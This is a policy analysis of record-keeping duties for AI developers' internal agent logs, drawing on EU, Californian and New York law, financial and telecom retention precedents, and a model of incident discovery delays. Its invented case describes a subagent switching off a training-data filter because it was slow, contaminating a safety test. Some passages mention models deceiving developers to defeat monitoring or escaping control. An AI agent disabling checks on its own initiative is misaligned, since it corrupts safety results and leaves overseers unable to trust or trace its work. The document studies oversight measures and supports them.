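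Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must complete a form for each model they place on the market, describing its design, training and intended uses. They keep earlier versions of this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. Under the safety chapter, they also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, and reports of serious incidents for at least five (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

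Some of this documentation concerns internal use. As Pistillo notes, a signatory's report on a model must describe how people have used it and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. An official who read such a report might learn that agents prepare the company's training data, but not what changes a particular agent made to a filter.

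If the developer intends to release a model, the safety duties also apply before release, because the Act requires providers of these models to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The duties are least certain for a model that the company never intends to release.

The code comes closest to requiring logs in its rules on incidents. An incident report must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events, which is difficult without a record. A prudent signatory would therefore keep logs for a while. But the duty to report applies only to serious incidents, meaning a death, major harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach such as the theft of a model. A contaminated safety test is none of these, so the developer in the invented case would not have had to report it.

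### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use, which avoids the dispute over scope that has arisen under the AI Act. Both apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using around 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control.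 The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Both states also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. New York's Act exempts these summaries from freedom-of-information requests, so developers have less reason to be guarded in them.

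Such a summary falls well short of a log, and New York's Act gives officials no power to inspect the underlying records. The incident rules would not have helped in the invented case either, because the subagent hid nothing. Those rules cover a model that deceives its developer to defeat its monitoring, but only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act's only retention period covers redactions. A developer may black out trade secrets or security details in the documents it publishes, but must keep the redacted information for five years. SB 53 has the same rule. The rule lets an official who can obtain the full version compare it with the public one later. The RAISE Act does not specify when the five years begin, and the rule does not apply to logs or any other document that the developer never publishes.

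The duty to keep redacted information may also be hard to enforce. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The Act does not list losing the redacted information as a violation, and neither does the Californian penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote. By contrast, a broker that loses an e-mail breaks Rule 17a-4 whatever the e-mail contained.

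The reference to the framework lets developers make their own retention promises enforceable. If a company's published framework promises to keep logs of internal agents for two years, the company could be penalized in either state for deleting them after one. Neither state requires this promise, and in New York a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

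### New York's abandoned rule on test records

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. Its 2025 bill, S. 6953-B, required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

The March 2026 version repealed that text and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. Developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, but nothing in the Act requires them to keep the detailed records behind those summaries.

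In the invented case, the old rule would have preserved the safety questions and the model's answers, which an investigator could have compared with the training data to measure the contamination. Its retention period was also better suited to slow discoveries, because it would not have begun while people were still using the model. The rule would not have revealed who switched off the filter.

### Could New York's regulator require logs?

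When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the new office will be able to make rules to implement it "as needed". The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The Act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes information about what happened after a critical incident.

A supporter of logs could argue that a retention rule would help implement the Act's existing duties, because the office cannot rely on quarterly summaries or incident reports unless developers keep the evidence for them. The SEC defends its own record-keeping rules in much the same way.

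Developers would have good replies. The Act mentions reporting and publication, but not record-keeping or inspection, and its penalty provisions do not mention breaches of the office's rules. A court might also notice that the legislature enacted an explicit duty to keep test records and then removed it. It would be odd if the office could restore that duty by regulation, let alone impose a broader one.

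A narrow rule therefore has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. The office might require a developer to keep the material behind each quarterly summary, or to hand over the relevant part of its logs after a critical incident. A rule requiring developers to log every internal call to a model would probably need a new statute.

New York has at least made sure that officials will know whom to ask. From January, a large developer must file a statement naming itself, its main owners and three contacts before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further by letting officials demand code, data and weights, but these would not necessarily show how a company's AI agents had behaved during development.

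### Which records, for how long?

| Law | Record | Minimum period | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | Disputed, and in any case only for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 18, from the same dates | Technical and compliance documents for high-risk systems | 10 years | Same as above |
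| AI Act, Article 75a, added in July 2026 | Whatever data and documents the AI Office orders a company to retain | Set by the order | Possible, if the Act covers the system |
| Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Model documentation, including old versions | 10 years after release | Only for models placed on the market |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Records of safety and risk management | 10 years | Described in general terms; disputed for models never released |
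| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Serious incident reports | 5 years | Only after a serious incident |
| SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Only if the document discusses it |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, sent to the state | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Only if the document discusses it |
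| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, sent to the state | None | Yes |

The duties that clearly cover internal use require developers to produce summaries, and the one standing duty to keep raw logs does not cover most internal use. A developer could comply with every rule in the table and still delete the entry for 3 March the next morning, unless the AI Office had ordered it to keep the data or it had promised to do so in its own framework.

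## Are a developer's logs more like a broker's e-mails or a customer's phone records?

Logs of internal AI use are mostly like a broker's e-mails, because they record a company's own work on its own systems. A duty to keep them would cover few people unconnected to the company, whereas the Data Retention Directive covered almost everyone in Europe. But some log entries are closer to phone records, especially those that contain customers' data. Unlike brokers, AI developers do not need a licence, which makes it harder to give officials the same free access to their logs that the SEC has to brokers' records.

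### Five points of comparison

| | Broker's business messages | Telecom customers' records | Developer's usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct they record | The firm's and its staff's | The customers' | That of the developer's staff, contractors and software agents |
| Who chose a regulated business | The firm, when it registered, and its staff, when they took the job | The telecom company, but not its customers | The developer chose to build frontier models, but needed no licence |
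| Outsiders included | Customers, in their dealings with the firm | Practically everyone | Few, unless an agent reads customers' data |
| What they reveal | Content, mostly about business | Contacts, movements and habits, but no content | Content, mostly about work |
| Who holds them | The firm under scrutiny | A company that carries other people's messages | The company under scrutiny |

Keeping brokers' e-mails is easier to justify because brokers know the rules before they register, and traders can learn them before they take the job. Hardly anyone can live without a phone, so the same argument cannot justify keeping records of everybody's calls. AI developers are closer to brokers in this respect, because nobody has to train a frontier model and an engineer can ask what the company logs before joining.

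What the records reveal makes the comparison less favourable to logging. The CJEU worried that phone records, taken together, would expose people's habits and relationships. A year of an engineer's prompts could be similarly revealing, showing when she starts work, what she has trouble understanding and how much slower she became after her father died. Her employer could already learn some of this from her e-mails and code, but logs of an agent she consults forty times a day give a much fuller picture.

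An AI developer, like a broker, may itself be under investigation, which would give it a motive to destroy or alter its records. A telecom company usually has no stake in whether the record of a customer's call proves a crime. A rule for developers' logs would therefore need stronger protection against tampering than telecom retention laws did.

### The same trader on two phones

EU law is a good test of the two analogies because it deals with both kinds of record in the same area, insider dealing and other market abuse.

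Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms to record telephone conversations and electronic messages about client orders and about trades they make with their own money. The duty applies even if no trade follows. The EU law goes further than America's Rule 17a-4, which generally does not require brokers to record calls. EU firms must tell clients about the recording in advance and give them copies on request. They must also take all reasonable steps to stop staff from conducting this business on private devices that the firm cannot record.

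Firms keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. It might ask during a complicated investigation, according to ESMA's *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016).

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) decided *VD and SR*, a case about records held by telecom companies, on 20 September 2022. French prosecutors had charged two men with insider dealing, partly on the basis of phone records that the French financial regulator had obtained from telecom companies. The companies had to keep everyone's traffic data for a year. The men argued that this retention was unlawful and that French law had put no proper limits on the regulator's access.

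France, Estonia, Ireland and Spain replied that EU market-abuse law must implicitly allow general retention. That law lets financial regulators demand existing phone records and acknowledges that such records are sometimes the only evidence of insider dealing. The four governments argued that this power would be of little use if the companies had already deleted the records.

The court rejected this argument. Market-abuse law gives regulators access to "existing" records but does not authorise governments to make telecom companies keep such records in the first place. The ordinary rules on telecom data therefore applied, and these did not allow France to keep everyone's traffic data for a year to fight market abuse. The judgment did not automatically free the two men, because national courts decide whether to admit evidence that came from unlawful retention. According to the court's press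 release, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-339/20* (2022), those courts must disregard such evidence in some cases where the defendants cannot effectively challenge it.

Suppose a trader in Paris tells a friend about a secret takeover. If he calls about a client's order on the firm's line, the firm must record the call and keep the recording for five years. If he calls his friend from his own phone that evening, France cannot make the phone company keep even the time and number under a rule that covers everyone's data. The crime might be the same, and the second call might be better evidence of it.

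### What explains the difference?

The sensitivity of the data cannot be the whole explanation. MiFID II recordings contain what people said, while the French telecom records contained only the circumstances of their calls, yet firms keep the recordings at least five times as long. The usefulness of the evidence cannot fully explain it either, because the court accepted in *VD and SR* that phone records may be the only evidence an investigator has.

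A better explanation is how the people in the records are connected to the business that the law regulates. The court observed that the retention duties in the market-abuse regulation apply only to financial firms, and only to data about their own transactions and services. The French telecom law, by contrast, applied to all users and all means of communication. The ePrivacy Directive makes a similar distinction. It protects the confidentiality of communications on public networks but allows lawful recording in the course of business to provide evidence of a transaction or other business communication.

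This explanation fits the trader well. On the firm's line, he acts for a business that has accepted special rules, and the recording is limited to that business, while on his own phone he is a customer like any other. It also explains why MiFID II requires firms to keep trading off private devices instead of requiring phone companies to record calls on them.

But the court was not asked in *VD and SR* whether MiFID II itself goes too far, and at least one EU body thought the original proposal did. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2012), who advises EU lawmakers on privacy, accepted that firms would have to record the content of calls to prove the terms of a transaction. But he wrote that recording content to help detect market abuse or to monitor compliance generally would be "excessive and disproportionate". According to Mondaq, a group of national data protection authorities later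 complained that the detailed rules appeared to ignore proportionality.

The supervisor also found that the European Commission had poorly justified its proposed three-year retention period. The Commission had relied partly on the EU's telecom retention law, which targeted serious crime, although the stated purposes of the recordings did not mention serious crime. The CJEU struck down the telecom law two years later. By then EU lawmakers were adopting a longer retention period for the recordings, and they kept the purpose the supervisor had objected to. A recital of MiFID II, quoted by Better Regulation, says that the records should prove the terms of orders and help "to detect any behaviour that may have relevance in terms of market abuse".

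A link to a regulated business is therefore probably necessary for this kind of retention in the EU, but it may not be sufficient. A law on AI logs would meet this condition if it covered only the developer's own use of its models. The ePrivacy Directive would probably not apply to a company's private system, because it mainly regulates services offered to the public, but data protection law and the Charter would. Lawmakers would have to state what the logs were for. A court could weigh a purpose such as "finding out who or what changed a model" against the intrusion, but "monitoring compliance" is so broad that it could justify recording almost anything.

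### Keeping records under the US Constitution

The parts of the U.S. Constitution that matter most are the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and the Fourth, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches and seizures.

The leading case on self-incrimination is *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). During the Second World War, price controls required a fruit and vegetable wholesaler to keep sales records. The government demanded the records and prosecuted him for breaking the price rules. He claimed Fifth Amendment protection, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the amendment does not cover records that the law requires a business to keep for a legitimate regulatory purpose. In 1968 the court limited this "required records" doctrine in two cases about gamblers, holding that the government cannot use it to make a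 group consisting mainly of suspected criminals document their own offences.

A logging duty for AI developers should easily satisfy that limit, since building models is legal and the duty's purpose would be safety. The doctrine may not be necessary, because corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and employees cannot invoke their own privilege to withhold company records they hold.

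In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that compulsory record-keeping is a seizure. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions. According to the court's summary, the challengers argued that a bank keeping records under compulsion acts as an agent of the government and so seizes its customers' records. The court reasoned that banks were parties to the transactions and that the government still needed legal process to obtain the records.

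Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court held that the record-keeping rules gave a depositor no constitutional interest in the bank's records of his account. According to the summary published by Tax Notes, access to those records remained subject to "existing legal process".

The CJEU treats keeping the records as an interference with privacy that the law must justify, even if nobody reads them, whereas in the United States constitutional problems mostly arise when an official asks to see them. An American law that merely required developers to keep usage logs would therefore face little risk under the Fourth Amendment, even if some entries mentioned customers.

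### Inspecting records under the US Constitution

Los Angeles required hotels to record information about their guests, keep it for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. Refusing to show it was a crime (*SCOTUS decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels could not get a neutral person to review a demand before they faced a penalty.

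Hotels still had to keep the registers after the ruling. The city attorney told the Los Angeles Times, in *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), that the ruling left "the lion's share" of the law in place. Inside Privacy explained that police could still get the registers with an administrative subpoena, an official demand that the hotel can challenge before complying. An officer who reasonably suspected that the hotel would tamper with its register could seize it while the challenge was pending.

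An AI inspectorate could work the same way. The developer would keep its logs, an official would subpoena, say, the entries from March, and the developer could ask a judge to narrow the request. In an urgent case, the official might secure a copy first and argue about access later. That would be important for records the developer could alter in seconds.

Officials can sometimes inspect a business without this kind of review if it is "closely regulated". The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because they posed no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Brokerage is not among the four, although Congress has allowed the SEC to examine brokers' records.

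The government could argue that frontier AI is riskier than hotels and perhaps junkyards. Developers would reply that risk alone is not enough. The court noted that most of the rules for hotels applied to many other businesses, and AI developers still have few rules specific to them. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection law must meet further conditions to be reasonable. A legislature that wanted its logging law to survive a legal challenge would be wise to include a subpoena procedure.

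*Patel* did not settle whether a city could require companies to hand over all their records routinely. In 2018, New York City passed a law ordering short-term rental platforms to send it detailed data about hosts every month. Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019). In a passage quoted by SDNY Blog, he called it "devoid of any tailoring" and compared it to sending every platform the same subpoena every month, forever. The law also gave platforms no neutral forum to object before the monthly deadline, as Van Voris reported in *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019).

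Data Protection Report (2019) pointed out that the right the law probably infringed belonged to the companies, not the hosts. An AI developer could therefore object to an order to upload its full logs every month even if they contained no personal data. The ruling was preliminary and came from one trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. Still, a rule that keeps the logs with the developer and lets officials request relevant parts is much less vulnerable to that objection. The quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require are also safer, since they leave out the underlying records.

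Customers and other outsiders may have rights of their own when officials want to read the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained a suspect's location history from his phone company. As little as seven days of data was enough, according to Wiley's *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026). The ruling qualified the reasoning in *Miller*, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company.

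On 29 June 2026 the court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. The court held by six votes to three that obtaining even a few hours of a user's location history from Google is a search (UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information in this sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The court left the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

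Both cases concern police obtaining records, so neither prevents a law from requiring companies to keep them. They also don't help a developer that wants to hide its own agents' work. But if an internal agent had processed customers' location histories and the log contained copies, officials might need a warrant to read the copies. Private conversations with a chatbot can be as revealing as a list of places, so a customer could make a similar argument about those. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on that argument.

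### Employees' private lives at work

Employees of a regulated business still have some privacy, at least in Europe. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. This court is separate from the CJEU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company prohibited personal use of its computers. For about a week in July 2007 it recorded his messages, and when he denied using the account privately, it confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

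The European court found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life. It held that an employer can restrict private conversations at work but cannot reduce an employee's private social life there to nothing. The Romanian courts should have checked whether the company had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages, and how closely. They should also have asked how far the monitoring went, whether the company had good enough reasons, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what the consequences were for him. The court required a stronger reason for reading messages than for recording that they were sent.

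In *Bărbulescu*, an employer monitored a worker for its own purposes, whereas a logging law would require the employer to keep the records. That changes who must provide the justification, but the questions would be much the same. A complete log would include an engineer's question to the company's model about a rash, even if she asked it during her lunch break. If the company has told her about the log and no manager can browse it, the intrusion is much smaller than in *Bărbulescu*. If her manager can search a year of her prompts before deciding on her promotion, the safety log has become a tool for supervising her.

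Brokers face the same problem with their archives, and *Bărbulescu* cannot sensibly be read as requiring them to stop archiving. But the judgment undermines the simple argument that everything typed on a company system belongs to the company.

### Customers' data, trade secrets and agents

Suppose an internal agent reads 20,000 customer conversations to find out why people are cancelling their subscriptions. If the log contains everything the agent read, it holds a second copy of what thousands of people told a chatbot about their marriages, debts or illnesses. Those people did not choose to work for an AI developer, and their conversations are not evidence of how the developer built its models. These log entries are more like a customer's phone records than a broker's e-mails, and they may be more intrusive than phone records because they include the content of the conversations.

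Recordings under MiFID II also include outsiders, but the client has been warned about the recording and is talking to the firm about a trade. A customer who asks a chatbot about a divorce has no similar connection to an internal agent's later work. A usage log could record which file the agent opened without copying its contents. This would keep most outsiders' information out of the log, but an investigator would then depend on the original file still existing.

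A developer's logs could also reveal trade secrets, such as how it prepares training data, which experiments failed and where its security is weak. Keeping the logs does not disclose these secrets, though it creates a target for thieves. The main legal issue arises when officials obtain the logs. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Companies can use this ruling to demand confidentiality, but not to avoid record-keeping altogether. Brokers also have valuable secrets, including their trading strategies, and must still show their records to the SEC.

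Software agents raise the fewest privacy problems, but they fit neither analogy well. Under current law, an agent has no privacy interest of its own and no privilege against self-incrimination. If one subagent instructs another to find the slowest step in data loading, keeping that message intrudes on nobody's privacy, unless it repeats something about a person. As agents do more of the work, such messages will make up a growing share of the log, and the privacy objection drawn from phone records will apply to less of it.

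A broker's e-mails can show what he believed, and his firm may be responsible for what he did. An AI agent's messages are weaker evidence of why it acted, and no law yet treats the agent as an employee whose conduct is automatically attributed to the company. SIFMA argued for excluding AI inputs and outputs from brokers' record-keeping duties because no natural person is communicating. For internal logs, that is a reason to keep the record, because nobody will be able to say later what happened.

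### Brokers have a licence and developers do not

The best objection to the broker analogy is that brokers receive a licence in return for their duties. Only registered firms may do a broker's business, and they owe duties to the customers whose money they handle. Their records show whether they have fulfilled those duties. A frontier developer has no comparable licence and owes the public no general duty that its logs could show it had broken. On this view, a logging law would impose the most burdensome part of securities regulation on developers without the licence and duties that make it fair for brokers.

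Financial record-keeping rules can also protect people who never deal with the firm. MiFID II requires firms to record calls about trades with their own money, where there is no client to protect. The purpose is to protect the market as a whole. A developer whose damaged model helps build two others can likewise harm people who are not its customers.

The law can require a business to keep records even if it isn't licensed in a closely regulated trade. In *Patel*, the hotels won and the Supreme Court found that they were not closely regulated, but the city could still require them to keep registers. The case establishes that a legislature may impose such a duty, but not whether it should.

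Some of the missing duties now exist. Under the Californian and New York laws, a developer can be penalised for false statements about catastrophic risk, and a log would be evidence of whether a statement was true. New York also requires large developers to file a statement, but this is not a licence, because the company does not have to prove that it is competent or trustworthy.

These duties are much narrower than a broker's because they concern catastrophes. A legislature that wanted logs for more ordinary failures would have to define those failures. Otherwise, the developer could reasonably ask what the records were supposed to prove.

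A licence also identifies who must keep records and makes it easier to justify inspecting those records. A threshold for computing power and revenue can identify who must keep them, as it does in California and New York. But it doesn't make inspections easier to justify, because a company doesn't agree to let officials examine its files whenever they like just by spending a lot on computing. In the EU, the AI Office can inspect companies without licensing them, but only to check duties under the AI Act. In the United States, the SEC can examine a broker's records at any time, whereas an unlicensed AI developer would have a good claim to contest each demand for its logs before handing them over.

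## How long should the logs be kept?

A developer that can contest each demand for its logs can also delay, and entries may expire while a judge considers the request. The retention period therefore has to cover the months before anyone notices that something went wrong and the weeks it then takes to stop the deletion. There seem to be no published figures on either interval for AI companies, but the periods in existing laws and the age of the data that police have requested from telecom companies are a rough guide.

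### From 30 days to ten years

Lawmakers and companies have chosen periods for comparable records that run from a month to a decade.

| Period | Records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Anthropic's stored inputs and outputs, by default, as of 2025 | Company policy, not a legal minimum |
| 3 months | IP addresses, under a German draft law | Tracing an online offence to an internet connection |
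| 6 months | Logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act | Spotting risks and monitoring the system in use |
| 6 months to 2 years | Telecom data under the Data Retention Directive, until 2014 | Investigating serious crime |
| 3 years | American brokers' messages and order memoranda | Evidence of orders and of what brokers told customers |
| 5 years | Recorded calls and messages under MiFID II | Proving the terms of orders and detecting market abuse |
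| 5 years | Passages that AI developers redact under Californian and New York law | Letting officials compare the full text with the public one |
| 6 years | American brokers' ledgers | Lasting from one occasional examination to the next |
| 10 years | Technical documentation under the AI Act | Showing how the provider designed and tested a system |

None of these periods appears to be based on measurements of how long problems go undetected. The longest mostly cover finished documents and firms' records of their own dealings. Periods of a year or less are more typical for raw records about individuals, where each extra month of retention adds to the intrusion on privacy.

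Telecom retention periods vary considerably because each EU country has set its own rules since 2014. The next table shows the main periods that Mildebrath and González Vidal list for ten member states, and how long a preservation order can last.

| Country | Retention duty | Preservation order |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | None | 12 months |
| Estonia | 12 months | No period specified |
| France | 1 to 5 years, depending on the data | As long as necessary |
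| Germany | Subscriber data only, until a year after the contract ends | No specific power |
| Ireland | 1 year by default, up to 2 for some data; calls and internet metadata at most 12 months, and only under a national security order | 90 days |
| Italy | 24 months for telephone data, 12 for internet data, 30 days for unanswered calls; in effect 72 months for organised crime and terrorism | 90 days, up to 6 months in all |
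| Poland | 12 months | 90 days |
| Portugal | 1 year for identity data and IP addresses; traffic and location data only with a judge's prior approval | 3 months, renewable up to 1 year |
| Slovenia | None | 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Spain | 12 months, adjustable between 6 months and 2 years | 90 days, renewable once |

An exception can shorten or lengthen retention only if the company can tell, when it writes the record, whether the exception applies. Under Italy's rules, the 72-month period applies only to investigations of organised crime or terrorism. But a phone company cannot know on the day of a call whether the caller will later be investigated for either, so it has to keep everyone's records for six years, and only the rules on access distinguish between cases. Italy's data protection authority objected that this was disproportionate. The country's highest criminal court has repeatedly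 upheld it, partly because a judicial authority controls access.

Germany's entry may soon change. The Federal Government's *Draft Law on the Introduction of IP Address Storage* (2026) would combine the three-month duty to store IP addresses with a new power to freeze certain traffic and location data for up to three months. The law firm Gleiss Lutz (2026) expected the act to take effect before the end of the year but to face further challenges under EU law. Most EU governments would prefer a retention period of about a year, and in any case at least six months.

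### How old is the data that investigators request?

The European Commission evaluated the Data Retention Directive in 2011, while it was still in force. Member states reported that about 70% of the data police requested was three months old or less at the time of the first request, and about 90% was six months old or less. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, logs kept for six months would already have been deleted in about one case in ten by the time they were requested.

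Nine years later the European Commission's *Study on the retention of electronic communications non-content data* covered the ten countries listed above. Police in countries with a retention duty most often asked for data up to a year old, while those in countries without one most often asked for data three to six months old. Only Estonia and Germany could break their requests down by age. In both countries, most requests were for data no more than six months old, although Estonia had a retention duty and Germany was not enforcing one.

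These figures are biased toward recent data, because police soon stop asking for data that companies have deleted. If a country makes companies keep data for six months, its statistics will contain hardly any requests for data eight months old, however many cases needed it. This bias would produce a difference like the one between countries with and without a retention duty. Estonia is some evidence that the bias does not explain everything, since police there could have asked for older data and usually did not.

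The figures also count every request equally. Missing-person cases and many thefts produce requests within hours. Some police forces want longer periods for fraud, cybercrime and images of child abuse because these often come to light much later. A contaminated safety test resembles fraud in this respect, because nothing visibly breaks and the false result looks like good news to the people who would have to question it.

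### Does keeping the data work?

Most of the evidence that telecom retention helps the police is anecdotal. In the Commission's 2020 study, law enforcement bodies could not provide reliable statistics on how often retained data had decided a case, though some interviewees described indirect benefits. *General data retention / effects on crime* (2020), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), presents national retention laws alongside crime rates and clearance rates (the share of recorded offences that police solve). This comparison cannot show whether a law caused a change in either rate.

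Germany offered a better test in principle, because its constitutional court struck down the national retention law on 2 March 2010 and researchers could compare police results before and after. Criminologists who tried this concluded in 2012 that they could not yet reliably measure the effect. The period before the ruling was also abnormal, because the court had already restricted access to the data by a temporary order, and police investigating online offences had been almost entirely unable to use it.

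In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated the value of tracing communications, but said it had "no doubt" that tracing could be of considerable importance to law enforcement.

In *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*, Maennig and Wilhelm (2023) made the first attempt to measure the effect of data retention laws on crime across Europe. They used data from 147 regions in twelve countries between 2000 and 2019. Because countries introduced these laws at different times and some later cancelled them, the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in crime where a law has just started with the change over the same years where no law yet applies. They controlled for income, unemployment, age, population density and education.

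Total crime did not change significantly in the year a law began. Compared with the comparison regions, total crime was about 4.9% lower after one year, 8.3% lower after two and 9.7% lower after three. Property crime was about 8% lower after two years. The economists found no reliable effect on violent crime, which had already been diverging between the two groups of regions before the laws began. When a country cancelled its law, total crime rose by 2% in the same year and was around 4% higher in the years after. Property crime was 8 to 10% higher.

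The 2026 version of the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* covers eleven countries and reports that property crime fell by 7 to 8% two years after a data-retention law took effect. Clearance rates rose only slightly, so Maennig attributes most of the fall to offenders becoming more afraid of being caught. He adds that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

These results warrant caution. The usual statistical method for such data, a two-way fixed-effects regression, gave the opposite answer, with crime slightly higher after a law began. Maennig and Wilhelm reject that estimate because the method can compare regions adopting a law with regions that already have one, which may reverse the sign of the result. Their preferred method avoids this problem and is the better choice here, but it leaves few comparisons for the later years because most of the countries adopted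 their laws between 2007 and 2009. The three-year estimates depend heavily on the last countries to adopt, chiefly Slovakia, Austria and Belgium.

The working paper also calculates its margins of error as if each region were a separate experiment. The laws were national and the sample has only twelve countries, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Leaving out regional time trends cuts the three-year effect from 9.7% to 5.9%. The paper prints identical estimates for property crime with and without those trends, so one of the two tables is probably wrong. The fall in crime may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

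The study is little help in choosing a period, because it measures only whether a country had a retention law, not whether companies kept the data for six months or two years. Its main finding also transfers poorly to AI developers. Logging every call might deter an engineer who wanted to hide something, but the subagent in the invented case turned off a filter because the filter was slow, not because it expected to escape detection. The argument for usage logs therefore rests mostly on being able to find out afterwards what happened, the benefit for which the telecom evidence is weakest. But that evidence may understate how useful usage logs could be, because police can often solve a burglary without phone records, while a usage log may be the only record of what an agent read and did.

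### A model of late discovery

Suppose that every incident leaves its evidence in the log on the day it happens, and that the developer deletes each entry after a period *T*. An investigator can then trace an incident only if someone discovers it within *T*. Among the incidents that people eventually discover, the traceable share is therefore the share they discover within *T*.

The simplest assumption about discovery delays is that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light each month, however long it has stayed hidden. Delays then follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is *m* months and logs are kept for *T* months, the traceable share is 1 − e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>. With an average delay of four months, the share is 78% if logs are kept for six months, 95% for twelve and 99.8% for twenty-four.

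The four-month average is an assumption. The Commission's 2011 figures fit an average of about two and a half months, but the bias described above makes that too low. Suppose the true average were four months and companies deleted everything at six. About 68% of the requests that companies could still answer would then concern data three months old or less, close to the 70% that the Commission reported, but the share of all requests would be only 53%. An evaluator using those statistics would conclude that six months was long enough, even though more than a fifth of all requests concerned data that had already been deleted.

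If the average delay were eight months, every retention period would have to double to preserve the same share of cases, and twelve months would preserve only 78%. Under this model, a period three times the average delay always preserves 95%.

The other weakness is the assumption that a hidden incident is as likely to surface in its twentieth month as in its first. People find a crashed training run the same day, but a subtle fault that goes unnoticed for a few months has already passed the obvious checks and may stay hidden much longer. To represent this, suppose that 80% of incidents take an average of two months to discover and the other 20% take an average of twelve, which keeps the overall average at four months.

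| Retention period | All incidents average 4 months | Mixture with the same average | The slow 20% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 33% | 8% |
| 3 months | 53% | 67% | 22% |
| 6 months | 78% | 84% | 39% |
| 12 months | 95% | 92% | 63% |
| 24 months | 99.8% | 97% | 86% |
| 36 months | 99.99% | 99% | 95% |
| 60 months | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

Compared with the simple model, the mixture makes short retention periods look slightly better, because most incidents come to light quickly, but makes long periods look worse. With the same average delay, a twenty-four-month period loses one incident in 400 under the simple model and about one in 37 under the mixture. To choose a retention period, a developer would therefore need to know how its slowest discoveries are distributed as well as the average delay.

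The last column matters most if incidents that are discovered slowly are also the serious ones. That seems plausible, because a fault that goes undetected for a year can spread into other models during that time. A twelve-month rule preserves the logs for 92% of all incidents in the mixture but loses them for more than a third of the slow ones.

The model also leaves out the delay between discovering a problem and stopping the deletion. A tester has to report the problem, and someone has to decide to investigate it. If this takes a month, a twelve-month retention period works like an eleven-month one, and the simple model's 95% falls to 94%. A one-month period would preserve no logs from before the discovery.

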